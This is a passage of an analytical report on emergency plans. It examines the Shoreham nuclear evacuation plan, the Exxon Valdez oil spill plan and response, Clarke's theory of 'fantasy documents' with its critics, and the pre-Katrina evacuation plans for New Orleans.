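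The claim about justification fits the case well, since LILCO needed a plan to get a licence and kept revising it until it satisfied the judges, though it never satisfied the county. The claim about learning fits less well. LILCO ran more drills later in 1986, and the NRC's staff saw improvement in how quickly LERO sent out its field workers, although communication problems persisted and only LILCO's contractors had observed the drills. The licensing rule had at least forced the company to rehearse in front of critics, which nobody had required of the big cities in crisis relocation.

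Clarke objects to treating nuclear war like a natural disaster, and he makes the same objection to utilities' plans for reactor accidents. According to Guillén's summary, utilities deal with storms constantly and with reactor accidents hardly ever, so they base their accident plans on their storm plans. LILCO likewise drew on other kinds of disaster in its argument about the bus drivers. But the danger from a reactor is invisible, and at Three Mile Island it led far more residents to leave than the governor had advised to go. Nobody at Shoreham could show whether it would also lead the drivers to leave instead of evacuating residents.

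## The Prince William Sound oil spill plan and the Exxon Valdez

Tankers load Alaskan crude oil at Valdez, a small port on Prince William Sound where the trans-Alaska pipeline ends. Just after midnight on 24 March 1989, one of them, the Exxon Valdez, left the shipping lanes to avoid ice and struck Bligh Reef. It spilled 10.8 million gallons of oil, or about 257,000 barrels. People then had to carry out the spill plan, whereas nobody ever had to use the plans for Shoreham or for nuclear war.

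The plan belonged to Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, which seven oil companies had set up to run the pipeline and the terminal. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989) described it as a vague, 248-page document, perhaps two-thirds of it maps and equipment lists. Clarke had spent ten days in Alaska that July interviewing officials and collecting papers.

### What Alyeska promised

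The plan contained scenarios for spills of 4,000 and 200,000 barrels. State regulators had insisted on the larger scenario. Alyeska gave it about two pages and began by calling such a spill "highly unlikely".

Alyeska set both scenarios in good weather, with seas under five feet, waves under two feet, currents below 1.6 knots and at least two miles' visibility. The wind blew at 8 knots in the smaller spill and only 5 knots in the larger. Boom (a floating barrier that holds oil in place) and skimmers (machines that lift oil off the water) would arrive within two and a half to five hours. Alyeska also assumed that every agency would understand its role and do its part on time.

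Alyeska then accounted for all 200,000 barrels. Crews would recover half of the oil, 100,000 barrels, at sea, including oil they washed off the rocks and skimmed up later. They would recover another 30,000 barrels from the shore, so they had to collect 130,000 barrels in total, or 65% of the spill. Of the rest, 30,000 barrels (15%) would evaporate, 30,000 would disperse naturally, and 10,000 (5%) would "remain in the environment". Clarke could not work out how the oil that remained differed from the oil that dispersed. If there was no real difference, 40,000 barrels would remain.

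The Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990), which the state legislature created to investigate the disaster, found a letter in which Alyeska estimated that a 200,000-barrel spill would happen once in 241 years. The company expected the terminal to operate for 30 years. If its estimate was right, the chance of at least one such spill in that time was about 12%.

### How the state came to approve the plan

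Officials at Alaska's Department of Environmental Conservation had criticized Alyeska's planning from the beginning. In 1976 Randy Bayliss, a regional supervisor, proposed giving anyone who reviewed the company's draft plan for the terminal sick leave for the hours spent on it. The following year he wanted about 60,000 feet of boom for the port and another 80,000 feet around the sound. Alyeska refused to buy more than 11,000 feet or to station any in the sound. A Coast Guard commander proposed keeping a barge of response equipment near Bligh Island, just east of the reef that the Exxon Valdez later hit, but the proposal was not adopted.

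The state had little power to insist. Oil companies sued over a 1976 law that let Alaska regulate tankers, and a federal court struck down parts of it. In 1982 Dan Lawn, who ran the department's Valdez office, wrote that the oil recovery rates in the plan were 80% too high. The department approved the plan the next January, noting that Alyeska had demonstrated "on paper" its ability to clean up a major spill.

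Alyeska replaced its full-time spill team with terminal workers who had other duties. In April 1984 Jim Woodle, the terminal's marine superintendent, warned the company's president that there was "serious doubt" Alyeska could clean up even a medium-sized spill, and the company dismissed him within hours.

The department reviewed the next edition of the plan more closely. In November 1986 it made Alyeska hold an unannounced exercise, using oranges to represent oil, and one official judged the result acceptable, though "not by a wide margin". In June 1987 the department approved the plan on condition that Alyeska change five pages. When the reprinted version still had discrepancies, the official in charge sent comments but expected Alyeska to deal with them at the next renewal, in 1990. Bill Ross, a former head of the department, explained that the department's only real sanction was the "nuclear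 one" of shutting down the pipeline, which he had never thought about doing.

Clarke blamed collective complacency and coined the term "disqualification heuristic" for the habit of filtering out evidence of danger. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission's documents support him about Alyeska and the officials who signed the approvals, but not about the department's field staff, who had complained for more than a decade. The field staff's problem was a shortage of people and the lack of any penalty short of closing the terminal.

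### The first three days

Alyeska learned of the grounding at 12:30 a.m. Its response barge was empty. Workers had taken off the equipment to clean it after a small spill in January, and a winter storm had then damaged the bow. Only one employee on duty could operate the forklift that moved equipment to the dock, and only he could operate the crane that lifted it aboard. Several feet of snow covered much of the equipment. The barge reached the tanker at 2:54 p.m., 14 hours and 24 minutes after Alyeska heard the news, though the company had promised it within five hours.

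At about 6 a.m. an Alyeska manager flew over the wreck and asked by radio whether the crew wanted boom around the ship. To his surprise, an Exxon official said no. Responders surrounded the tanker with boom at 11 a.m. on Saturday, 35 hours after it ran aground. An hour later Exxon formally took over the response from Alyeska. Exxon had told the state in 1982 that it would probably manage any major spill from its own ships, but state officials apparently never considered how that would affect the Alyeska plan.

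Alyeska and Exxon also wanted to spray dispersants, chemicals that break oil into droplets that mix into the water. At the plan's ratio of one gallon of dispersant to 20 gallons of oil, this spill needed 540,000 gallons. Clarke put the need at nearly 500,000 gallons and the supply on hand at 4,000. Stocks elsewhere in Alaska brought the total to about 21,000 gallons, enough for 4% of the oil. The terminal had no spraying equipment. The aircraft Exxon brought in carried 5,500 gallons at a time, so treating the whole spill would have taken 98 flights.

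The first dispersant test, on Friday evening, failed because the sea was too calm to mix the chemical into the oil. Alyeska had assumed calm water for its skimmers, but dispersants, its other main tool, needed waves. By Sunday the sea was rough enough for a successful test, and that evening the Coast Guard officer in charge authorized spraying on most of the slick. A storm arrived that night, with winds of 73 miles an hour. It drove the leading edge of the oil more than 40 miles from the reef and whipped much of the slick into a brown froth that could not be dispersed or burned on a large scale.

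By the time the wind rose, responders had recovered, dispersed or burned about 1.5% of the oil. Over the following months, the oil reached 1,244 miles of coastline. Government scientists later estimated that the entire cleanup, which lasted several summers, recovered about 14% of the oil.

### A good plan badly executed, or a plan that could not work

Many Alaskans told Clarke that the strategy was sound and that people had bungled it, and some good evidence supported them. For most of the first three days, Prince William Sound was about as calm as Alyeska had assumed, so the weather was not to blame. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that a loaded barge could have reached Bligh Reef within the promised five hours. On Friday evening, state officials saw only two of the area's seven skimmers working. One official compared the responders to an airline pilot who loses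 an engine and radios the company's chief executive to ask what to do. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission itself wrote that a good plan, well implemented, might have kept the oil from reaching shore.

Clarke thought that the plan was fundamentally flawed and that no amount of boom could have held a slick so large. The timing of the spill supports him, because the tanker lost 5.8 million gallons, more than half of the total, in the first three and a quarter hours. Even if the barge had been on time, it would have arrived after most of the oil had escaped. The tug and skimmers that went out on Friday also had room for only about 180 barrels between them, and the skimmers stopped at sunset because the crews had nowhere to put more oil.

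Responders using two skimmers had collected 210 barrels in a little over four hours. At that rate, recovering 100,000 barrels would have taken about twelve weeks of continuous work. Using all seven skimmers might have cut this to a little over three weeks, but the storm came in three days. Barges with room for 60,000 barrels had arrived by Saturday morning, yet responders had collected only 2,000 barrels by early Sunday afternoon, so storage was not the only thing limiting recovery.

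According to GAO's *Adequacy of Preparation and Response Related to Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (1989), Alyeska had assembled people and equipment only for the most likely accident and had no adequate plan for a large one. The National Response Team's *The Exxon Valdez*, a report to the president, described Exxon, Alyeska, the state and the federal government as unprepared. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission, despite its remark about a well-implemented plan, concluded that cleanup methods everywhere "remain primitive and inadequate".

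The larger scenario was therefore unworkable as written, and Alyeska's neglect made the result worse. Faster work might have saved some beaches, but it could not have recovered close to 65% of the oil. These problems could have been found before the spill. Lawn had questioned the recovery rates seven years earlier, and anyone could have checked how much dispersant was in stock.

The defence that the plan suited a smaller emergency is stronger. In January 1989 the tanker Thompson Pass leaked 71,000 gallons, about 1,700 barrels, at the terminal. Alyeska already had boom around the ship and contained the oil. George Nelson, then Alyeska's president, later said that the plan was a good one for the most likely spill, of one or two thousand barrels. Lawn graded the response a C overall but an A for initial containment, which gives Nelson's claim some support. But Alyeska had also endorsed a scenario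 for a spill of 200,000 barrels.

Alyeska also needed the plan because it could not legally operate the terminal without one approved by the state. The mayor of Homer, a fishing town that the oil later threatened, told the Alaska Oil Spill Commission that when fishermen objected to putting the terminal at Valdez, they were shown a plan and told, "You are protected." He said an Alyeska engineer had since admitted knowing that nobody could protect the beaches. This is second-hand testimony from an angry man, but if it is accurate, the plan comes closer to a fantasy document than crisis relocation did, because it had an audience that believed it. Not everyone was convinced, however. About an hour before the grounding, Riki Ott, a biologist on the board of the Cordova fishermen's association, told a meeting in Valdez that a major spill would happen eventually.

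### The defence of Sawmill Bay

The best-known success of the response came from Cordova, a town on the sound where almost everyone depends on commercial fishing. Salmon hatcheries in the sound were about to release young fish, which oil can kill at three or four parts per million, too little to see on the water. By noon on the first day, the Cordova fishermen had 75 boats ready to help, but Alyeska and Exxon did not accept their offers.

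According to Clarke, the fishermen asked Exxon and then the state to put boom around the hatchery at Sawmill Bay, and neither did. So they pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and saved the bay themselves. He thought they succeeded because they were "unencumbered by organization".

The Alaska Oil Spill Commission gives the state more credit. Dennis Kelso, who then headed the Department of Environmental Conservation, brought the fishermen together with Exxon and the Coast Guard at midnight on Monday. That meeting led to a "mosquito fleet" of fishing boats, which laid and tended boom around three hatcheries. The fishermen also had their own organization, Cordova District Fishermen United. Their success probably owed more to their boats, their knowledge of the currents, and their choice of a job small enough to finish than to a lack of bureaucracy.

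Even this small job took a lot of equipment. By 5 April, responders had laid 66,000 feet of boom around the Sawmill Bay hatchery alone. This was nearly two-thirds of all the boom in use and six times what Alyeska had been willing to buy in 1977.

Clarke also points out that Alyeska had promised in its 4,000-barrel scenario to protect Sawmill Bay within six hours. This criticism may be unfair, because two inlets in the sound have that name and the plan may have meant the other one. It lists Sawmill Bay together with Shoup Bay, which is close to Valdez, while the hatchery is at the other end of the sound.

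### The Oil Pollution Act and the new system

Before the spill, Alaska rather than the federal government had required Alyeska to have a plan. Many other states left such planning to the industry, and the Coast Guard believed it had no authority to check in advance whether a company was ready for a spill.

Congress changed the planning rules with the Oil Pollution Act of August 1990. Tanker owners must now plan for the loss of the entire cargo in bad weather, and secure the people and equipment for the response by contract or other means. These rules address two of the worst faults in the 1987 plan, its assumption of fair weather and its missing equipment, but oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico still wrote poor plans under the same law. The act also phased out single-hulled tankers. The Coast Guard estimated that a double hull would have reduced the Exxon Valdez spill by up to 60%. In Prince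 William Sound, the act required two escort vessels for loaded tankers and provided for a council of local residents to monitor the industry.

Alaska had already threatened, after the spill, to close the terminal unless Alyeska produced a better response system within 38 days, a threat that Ross never considered. Alyeska's experts and lawyers modeled the new system on the Sullom Voe oil terminal in Shetland, and the legislature later based its own requirements on their design. The operators of large tankers must now have access to enough equipment to contain and clean up 300,000 barrels of oil within 72 hours. That is more than the Exxon Valdez lost, and a hundred times what responders collected in the first three days of the spill. The figure is a planning standard, however, so an operator does not break the law merely by recovering less in a real spill.

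The new system is much stronger on the first of the five checks, because the tugs, barges and trained crews exist and hold regular exercises. Fishermen, whose help the companies had been slow to accept in 1989, now train for spills under contract. The escorts are probably the most valuable part, since a tug that keeps a drifting tanker off the rocks prevents a spill. But in December 2009, after scouting for ice, one of the system's own tugs, the Pathfinder, ran onto Bligh Reef and leaked diesel fuel.

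No tanker has had a comparable spill in the sound since 1989. This is encouraging, but tankers had also made more than 8,700 safe trips before the Exxon Valdez, and people thought they could relax partly because of that record. The main doubt now is about the weather, because loaded tankers may leave the sound in winds up to 45 knots and seas up to 15 feet, which are far too rough for skimmers. The residents' council has argued that tankers should not sail in conditions worse than those the escort crews have trained in.

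## Clarke's theory of fantasy documents and its critics

While Clarke was in Alaska studying the Exxon Valdez spill, he found in the Valdez public library that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. Near the end of the trip he described this to a former oil industry worker in an Anchorage bar, and remarked that the plans "read like fantasy documents". Clarke told the story in 2010, and added that his technical name for them was symbolic plans. In *Mission Improbable* he turned the remark into a general argument about why organizations promise things they can't do.

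### From an unknown danger to an accepted plan

The argument begins with an organization that wants to run something dangerous, such as a reactor or an oil terminal, and must show others that it could control an accident. It has little or no experience of such accidents, so nobody can say with confidence how likely one is or what would help. Economists call this uncertainty, and reserve "risk" for cases where people know the odds well enough to weigh them. A regulator can debate whether one large spill in 241 years is acceptable, but can do little with "we don't know". Guillén considers the book's key contribution to be its account of how organizations turn uncertainty into a risk that others will accept.

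Clarke argues that planners liken an unfamiliar danger to a familiar one. According to him, oil industry planners took assumptions from small spills on fairly enclosed waters, where cleanup can succeed, and applied them to a huge spill with little modification. Alyeska's figures support him. In its scenario for a spill of 4,000 barrels, crews would recover 2,500 barrels from the sea and the shore, or 62.5%. In its scenario for 200,000 barrels, a spill fifty times larger, they would recover 65%. It seems unlikely that an engineer starting from the size of the slick would have arrived at that figure.

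Experts, regulators or courts then accept the plan, and the activity goes ahead. The organization can cite the approved plan as evidence that the danger is under control.

The argument depends heavily on the analogy being bad. Experience of storms helps a utility with sirens, roads and telephone lists, even in a reactor accident. An analogy misleads only where the two dangers differ in something the plan relies on. For example, a crew can surround a small oil slick with boom before it spreads, but may be unable to do the same with a large one.

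### Why insiders find the plan convincing

In his 1989 report on the spill, Clarke described three barriers to foresight, which he called professional heuristics, over-organization and spurious consensus. They help explain how competent people can accept a weak plan.

Heuristics are mental shortcuts. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman pioneered research on how people use them to judge risks, but most of this work concerned the general public. Clarke argued that experts use them too, and that a shortcut can become a whole profession's way of seeing the world. His main example was the disqualification heuristic. When Vice-Admiral Clyde Robbins of the Coast Guard heard about the Exxon Valdez, he said, "That's impossible". He believed they had "the perfect system".

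People in Alaska had drawn comfort from 12 years without a catastrophic spill, but that record was only weak evidence that large spills happen as rarely as once in 241 years on average. At that rate, the chance of getting through 12 years without one is 95%, but at once in 20 years it is still about 55%. The record also gave no information about whether anybody could clean up a spill.

The heuristic also tends to exclude critics. At the 1977 licensing hearings on Three Mile Island, 55 experts testified in support of the plant, while its environmental critics could call only one. But organizations can resist the habit. Clarke cites research showing that air safety inspectors welcome even inaccurate accident reports, because these may still reveal a possible failure that nobody had anticipated.

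Clarke probably overstated his case when he wrote of an institutionalized belief that major spills were impossible. He also mentions that oil officials had told Congress accidents were "bound to happen", and Alyeska had estimated how often to expect one. People seem to have accepted that a large spill could happen but behaved as though it wouldn't happen to them.

Clarke used "over-organization" to mean that organizations build routines for the problems they meet often, and that these routines make them worse at anything else. His university, for example, found parking for most of its 35,000 undergraduates, but getting a refund for an overpayment took more effort than the refund was worth. Exxon was similarly good at exploring for oil and influencing politicians, but bad at managing a crisis. At least five plans covered a spill in Prince William Sound and contained instructions for more than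 a dozen organizations, so Clarke doubted that more coordination would solve the problem.

Clarke conceded that a strong version of this claim would be an overstatement, and one of his own examples counts against it. In 1984 a truck spilled its load of Navy torpedoes at a junction of several freeways near Denver, and the city took nine hours to find any information about how to respond. He put part of the blame on unclear jurisdictions, which seems to be a problem of too little organization. The sounder part of his idea is that organizations have few chances to develop a routine for rare events.

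A spurious consensus arises when an organization assumes that the public shares its view of a risk because few people are objecting. Oil provided 85% of the Alaskan government's budget, and public discussion focused on the benefits. Clarke says there was never a serious public debate about tanker spills, but the mayor of Homer recalled that fishermen did object and that somebody showed them a plan. If he was right, the plan helped end a debate that had already begun, which would support Clarke's theory better than a lack of debate does.

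### Licences, bargains and sincere planners

None of these habits of mind explains why a company would write an implausible plan at all. Usually it does so because someone has demanded a plan. Alyeska needed an approved plan to run its terminal, and LILCO needed one for Shoreham. A company in that position can hardly write that it would be helpless in a severe accident. The requirement exists to stop unprepared companies from operating, but it also gives them a strong motive to claim that they are ready. The regulator may have a motive to accept that claim, especially if the only alternative is to close the site.

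The implausible parts of a plan can also come from bargaining. The state had demanded Alyeska's two-page scenario for a 200,000-barrel spill over what Clarke calls strong objections from the company. The state got a large spill into the plan, and the company avoided buying the equipment to handle one. Neither side would have written that document on its own, and it took no conspiracy to produce it.

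Clarke rejected greed as an adequate explanation in 1989 because a company's wish to save money cannot explain why the Coast Guard grew complacent or why the state approved the plan. But it does help explain why Alyeska gave up its full-time spill team, so greed is compatible with Clarke's own explanation. Clarke gave money a larger role in 2010, when he wrote of the BP disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, "It's all about the money, not safety." But he was discussing pressure to drill quickly, and the motives for a spill plan may differ.

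Clarke also distinguishes fantasy from lying. A liar knows that the plan won't work, but Clarke thought that the officials and oil companies he accused of a "charade" might well believe in it. Robbins's astonishment suggests that he was sincere. Jim Woodle, the Alyeska superintendent who lost his job after warning the company's president, clearly did not believe in the plan, so a single company can contain both believers and doubters. The distinction affects the remedy, because penalties for false statements might deter a liar, but a sincere manager will probably change his mind only after watching a hard exercise go badly.

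### Decoupling

Two Stanford sociologists, Meyer and Rowan, had already offered a more general account of why organizations keep documents that they don't follow. *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) starts from researchers' repeated finding that people in organizations broke the rules and never carried out many of the decisions, even though most theories held that formal departments, policies and procedures spread because they coordinate work efficiently.

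Meyer and Rowan answered that formal structures also bring legitimacy. Laws, professions, public opinion and the courts' definitions of negligence all indicate what a responsible organization should have. When safety and pollution became public issues, for instance, organizations added safety and pollution programmes. Adopting the expected features makes an organization more likely to attract resources and survive, whether or not they improve its work. But the features often conflict with efficiency, so the organization leaves a gap between its formal structure and its staff's daily work, a practice known as decoupling. To preserve the gap, people replace inspection and evaluation with what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith".

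Emergency plans are unusually easy to decouple from practice. If a company's payroll procedure doesn't match its practice, employees will complain on payday, but a spill plan can be wrong for 12 years without causing anyone problems. Decoupling also helps explain why the Jiangsu community plans closely resembled one another. If the aim is to look like a responsible community, copying a neighbour's plan is an easy and sensible way to do it.

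Decoupling is often harmless, or even useful. A school that ignores its mission statement may teach just as well, and its teachers spend less time on paperwork. An emergency plan is different because its purpose is to tell people what to do during a disaster. If the plan has nothing to do with what staff can do, it won't help them when they need it.

Meyer and Rowan wrote theory and did not study emergency plans, so their work gives Clarke's theory a mechanism but no additional evidence. Their account does suggest a test. If decoupling depends on confidence, it should shrink when outsiders check the equipment and watch the staff use it. The 1986 exercise at Shoreham mildly supports this prediction, since LILCO trained more after the exercise went badly.

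### Whether an empty plan does any harm

Guillén's main complaint is that Clarke wavers over what fantasy documents do. In some places Clarke seems to say they have no effect, because the organization's daily routines continue as before. Towards the end of the book he says they make organizations less vigilant, and that prevention can suffer when staff believe there is an effective plan for dealing with failure. Guillén suspects the second view is correct but thinks the book needed a clearer and better-supported answer.

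Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, suggest how paperwork could do harm. They call a document that allows work to begin an "enabling device". For example, a contractor might not be allowed to dig a trench until he submits a risk assessment, so a supervisor changes the date on last month's form and the digging starts. Without the form, someone would have had to stop and might have looked at the trench. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that writing assumptions down makes them seem more real, that a document can satisfy people's need to have solved a problem when they haven't, and that managers may end up managing the document instead of the hazard. Lindsay Thomas similarly argues that American preparedness documents since September 11, 2001 give fiction the authority of fact by presenting speculation about the future as a description of the present.

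Hutchinson and colleagues' paper is theoretical, so it cannot establish how often any of this happens. But it helps with Guillén's question, because the effect of an empty plan depends on what would have happened without it. If the authorities would have let the terminal at Valdez open anyway, the plan made little difference to the danger. If they would have refused, the plan enabled every tanker voyage that followed. It is harder to show that a plan made people less careful. Alyeska gave up its full-time spill team in the early 1980s, but after several years without a disaster, its managers might have done that even without a plan.

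Dekker (2024) lists emergency response planning among safety programmes that turned out to yield little, alongside written safety policies and incident investigations. This supports Clarke less than it seems to, because even an excellent plan for a once-in-a-century accident would go unused in most years, so a low yield doesn't show that the plan is useless.

### Rival explanations

In *Disaster Response*, the emergency physician Erik Auf der Heide gives a less dramatic diagnosis than Clarke's. He describes the "paper plan syndrome", the illusion that a community is prepared because it has a written plan. A real plan also needs valid assumptions, resources, training and the acceptance of the people who will use it. The illusion can take hold even when nobody is trying to persuade an audience.

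One test for a fantasy document is whether the plan would still fail if its owner bought everything it lists and trained everyone it names. If the plan would work, it is a paper plan, and the owner should pay for the equipment and training. Alyeska's plan for a small spill was probably a paper plan, but its plan for a 200,000-barrel spill would have failed even with everything bought and everyone trained.

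In a later article, *The Importance of Evidence-Based Disaster Planning*, Auf der Heide (2021) put more weight on bad assumptions, which he traced to conventional wisdom that field research contradicts. On this view, planners are often just mistaken and would write better plans if they read the research. This hopeful account is incomplete, since Dan Lawn's department approved Alyeska's plan despite his warning about the recovery rates.

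*Disaster Response* also cites researchers' estimates that evacuating the area at risk from a hurricane would take 17 hours around Tampa Bay, 24 around Beaumont and Port Arthur in Texas, and 26 in Galveston. Officials could expect at most 10 to 12 hours of warning. A plan to evacuate Galveston after the warning would have been as unworkable as anything Clarke describes. This is awkward for Clarke because hurricanes are a familiar danger on that coast, so a plan can be unworkable even when officials have experience of the danger. A defender of Clarke could reply that officials knew hurricanes but had never moved so many people. The population of the Texas coast grew by 24.8% in the 1960s, compared with 14.2% nationally.

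Neglect also explains a good deal of poor preparation. White County, Arkansas, lies in Tornado Alley, yet when a tornado struck in 1952, only about 7% of people in its path had storm cellars. These households had no regulator to reassure, so that motive can't explain their lack of preparation. Auf der Heide argues that people usually give more attention to the priorities of daily life than to disasters.

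Allan McConnell and Lynn Drennan made a similar argument about governments in *Mission Impossible?* (2006). Crises are rare, so preparing for them competes with services that voters use every day. Planners need order and coherence, but the threats are uncertain and responsibility is split among many agencies. Realistic exercises are expensive, so organizations settle for symbolic ones. McConnell and Drennan concluded that preparation is difficult but not impossible. Their account predicts mediocre plans almost everywhere, whereas Clarke's predicts especially bad ones where an organization needs permission to do something dangerous. Both could be true, but McConnell and Drennan's account better explains a hospital with a half-empty fuel tank.

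E. L. Quarantelli and Russell Dynes, two founders of the Disaster Research Center, thought that both critics and planners paid too much attention to the document. They saw the value of planning mostly in the process. A fire chief who has sat through six meetings with the manager of the local hospital knows whom to call, even if neither of them ever opens the plan. If they are right, writing an unworkable plan could still leave a community better prepared.

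This defence works only if the people who attend the meetings will also respond to the emergency. A plan that a consultant writes alone has no such benefit, and at Shoreham the county police took no part in the planning. Participants must also be able to say that something won't work. American military planning offers an example. According to NDU Press (2015), planners must base contingency plans on current capabilities, and the plans can give the military and national leaders a basis for discussion. A general who reports that a war would require more ships than the country has may have written a useful plan, even though nobody can carry it out.

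The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky doubted the value of preparing for specific disasters at all. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he contrasted anticipation (predicting a danger and preventing the damage) with resilience (coping with damage that nobody predicted). He argued that money spent on the wrong prediction is wasted, while general wealth, knowledge and skills are useful against almost anything. The Cordova fishermen showed the value of resilience, but they also needed a great deal of boom, which has little use except in spills. Resilience works better for a recovery that takes years than for an emergency in which the first few hours matter most.

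### Lessons-learned reports and later work

Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that official reports on the lessons of a disaster are often fantasy documents too, written to prove that someone in authority has "done something". The next similar disaster may be decades away, which makes it hard to test whether anyone has learned anything, so people generally ignore the reports once they are published.

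Auf der Heide had observed that reviews after disasters too often become defences of what the reviewers' own organization did. He also reports that in 1980 the Airline Pilots Association warned the Federal Aviation Administration that Washington's National Airport had very limited means of rescuing people from the water, although most flights took off and landed over it. The same problems remained when an Air Florida jet crashed into the Potomac in January 1982.

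Birkland says "often", which allows for exceptions. The Oil Pollution Act dealt with two of the main faults that investigators had found in the Exxon Valdez response. A report is more than a gesture when its recommendations become legal duties, though oil companies can still comply badly.

More recent work has mostly approached Clarke's concerns indirectly. Clarke recommended that planners work through realistic worst cases. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, examines one reason this might work less well than hoped. In standard scenario planning, people imagine plausible futures instead of probable ones, in the hope of thinking beyond past events. But if they judge plausibility in much the same way as probability, they will reject the surprising futures that the method is supposed to reveal. The study includes an experiment on scenario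 planning but does not test whether emergency plans are fantasy documents.

Risk and Resilience Hub's *Business Continuity Theatre #4* (2026), a practitioner's comment rather than a study, points out that generative AI can now produce a business continuity plan that would comfortably pass an audit, complete with named resources, recovery steps and target times. A long, detailed plan was never good evidence that an organization was prepared, but it did suggest that somebody had spent several weeks thinking about the problem. An auditor can no longer assume even that, so exercises and equipment inspections become more important.

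### Whether the thesis can be refuted

A sceptic might complain that Clarke's theory can explain any outcome, because he can call a plan a fantasy if it fails and realistic if it succeeds. He can also call the plan a product of conflict if regulators fight over it, and call the consensus spurious if they accept it.

Part of the thesis avoids this objection, because an engineer can judge whether a plan is workable before any emergency. Evidence could also refute some of Clarke's claims. In 2010, for example, Clarke defined a successful oil spill response as one that recovers 20% of the oil and asserted that no response on open water had ever succeeded, which a single well-documented counterexample would disprove.

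The claim that plans are "fundamentally rhetorical", a phrase from the publisher's summary of Clarke's book, is harder to test. Almost every plan reassures somebody, so a researcher who looks for a symbolic use will find one. A more informative test would be what organizations do when nobody is checking. If a company keeps replacing its worn-out boom after the inspectors stop coming, it is probably not doing it for show.

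The way Clarke chose his cases is a more serious problem. Suppose regulators approve 100 plans, of which 20 are unworkable. A researcher who studies only those 20 will find that every one came from a company that needed a licence and had an official's signature on it. The same is true of the other 80, so these facts can't explain why the 20 are unworkable. Clarke didn't choose only plans that had failed in disasters, since the plans for nuclear war and Shoreham were never used. But he did concentrate on plans that looked implausible, which makes it difficult to say what causes such plans.

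Clarke had a partial answer to this criticism. In 1989 he wrote that he studied failures because "we usually learn more from critical examination than praise", and that organizations generally predict the future better than most other actors do. Guillén notes that Clarke also accepts that some planning works. But to show which conditions produce a good plan, Clarke would have needed to compare good and bad plans systematically.

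Clarke's 1989 report offers a starting point for such a comparison. In it, he praised the nuclear industry for training its operators in simulators and contrasted it with oil companies that planned for perfect weather. Yet he later treated the evacuation plan for a nuclear plant as a prime example of fantasy. Both judgments may be right, because a utility's operators can practise for an accident in the control room every few weeks, but the utility can hardly ever rehearse evacuating the surrounding towns. Comparing the two kinds of plan at several utilities would hold the owner, the reactor and the regulator constant, and would reveal more about the effect of practice than collecting more failures would.

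## Hurricane Katrina and the plans for New Orleans

Hurricane Katrina allows something close to that comparison, because in a single weekend Louisiana officials relied on one evacuation plan that worked and another that existed almost entirely on paper. The storm came ashore at 6:10 a.m. on Monday 29 August 2005. Levees and floodwalls gave way, and water covered about 80% of New Orleans. More than 1,500 people died, according to *Hurricane Katrina*, the 2006 report of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.

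### Plans at three levels of government

The city estimated in its Comprehensive Emergency Management Plan that about 100,000 residents had no transport of their own. *A Failure of Initiative*, the 2006 report of a House select committee, quotes the city's assurance that "transportation will be provided" to those who needed it. The Regional Transit Authority, which ran the buses, would lead, with help from the school board, Amtrak, the National Guard and others.

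The state had finished a new plan that spring for evacuating people by highway. Its emergency operations plan, signed in April 2005, made the state transportation department responsible for finding buses for people who could not drive out.

Federal agencies worked from the National Response Plan of December 2004. They normally waited for a state to ask for help, but in a catastrophe they could send it without a request. An annex to the plan covered that case, although officials were still working out the details when Katrina arrived. Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, never activated the annex.

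### Hurricane Pam

Officials had been trying to write a better plan for six years. In September 1998 Hurricane Georges narrowly missed New Orleans, which led state and federal planners to study what a direct hit would do. Louisiana asked FEMA for money in August 2000 and got no reply. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate report, describes how the effort repeatedly stalled and resumed until March 2004, when funding became available on condition that the state spend it by the end of September.

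Planners usually write a plan and then test it with an exercise. The Louisiana planners had only six weeks to prepare, so they designed an exercise first and used it to write the plan. They invented a slow-moving Category 3 storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded the whole city, killed 67,000 people and left 200,000 to 300,000 needing evacuation after it had passed. Over 300 people from federal, state, parish and voluntary agencies worked through the scenario for eight days in July 2004, and two weeks later the contractor had a 120-page draft.

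The participants agreed on much of what would happen after the flood. Mother Jones' *Remembering Hurricane Pam* (2005) says they covered shelters, the supplies to run them for 100 days, search and rescue staff, and debris removal, among other subjects. They did not cover evacuation before the storm. FEMA had found the original proposal of 14 topics too expensive, so the state cut six. It cut evacuation because other plans already dealt with it. A FEMA official recalled that the state "felt that they had that segment in hand".

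A follow-up session in September 2004 did not take place because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. Participants discussed transport in late July 2005. They considered the planning for distributing supplies complete, but the transport planning less than 10% done. They wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before landfall. A FEMA official suggested 5,000 buses a day to move 75,000 people daily. The transit authority estimated that each bus could carry 40 passengers and their luggage, in which case moving 75,000 people would take fewer than 1,900 buses. The planners had not yet settled even roughly how many buses they needed. The contractor delivered a hurried draft of the transport plan on 27 August, two days before the storm.

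### One million people by road

The highway evacuation went well, largely because of lessons from problems with the previous one. For Hurricane Ivan in September 2004, Louisiana first tried contraflow, in which all lanes of a highway carry traffic out of the danger area. Parishes argued over who should leave first, and cars jammed at Baton Rouge and Slidell. Some drivers lost 12 to 15 hours, and nursing home residents died on the road.

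*Pre-Storm Evacuations*, another chapter of the Senate report, describes how the state corrected the plan. Engineers routed traffic away from the two bottlenecks. Thirteen parishes signed an agreement that those nearest the Gulf would evacuate first, starting 50 hours before landfall, and that New Orleans and Jefferson Parish would wait until about 30 hours before. Mississippi agreed to take traffic in its own lanes, and the state and its partners distributed more than 1.5 million evacuation guides.

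Governor Kathleen Blanco started contraflow at 4 p.m. on Saturday and ended it 25 hours later, when no cars were waiting. About a million people left greater New Orleans, and the worst delays were two or three hours. This plan does well on the five checks in this report's opening section because the roads and police were in place, an earlier real storm had served as the exercise, and the state had fixed the faults.

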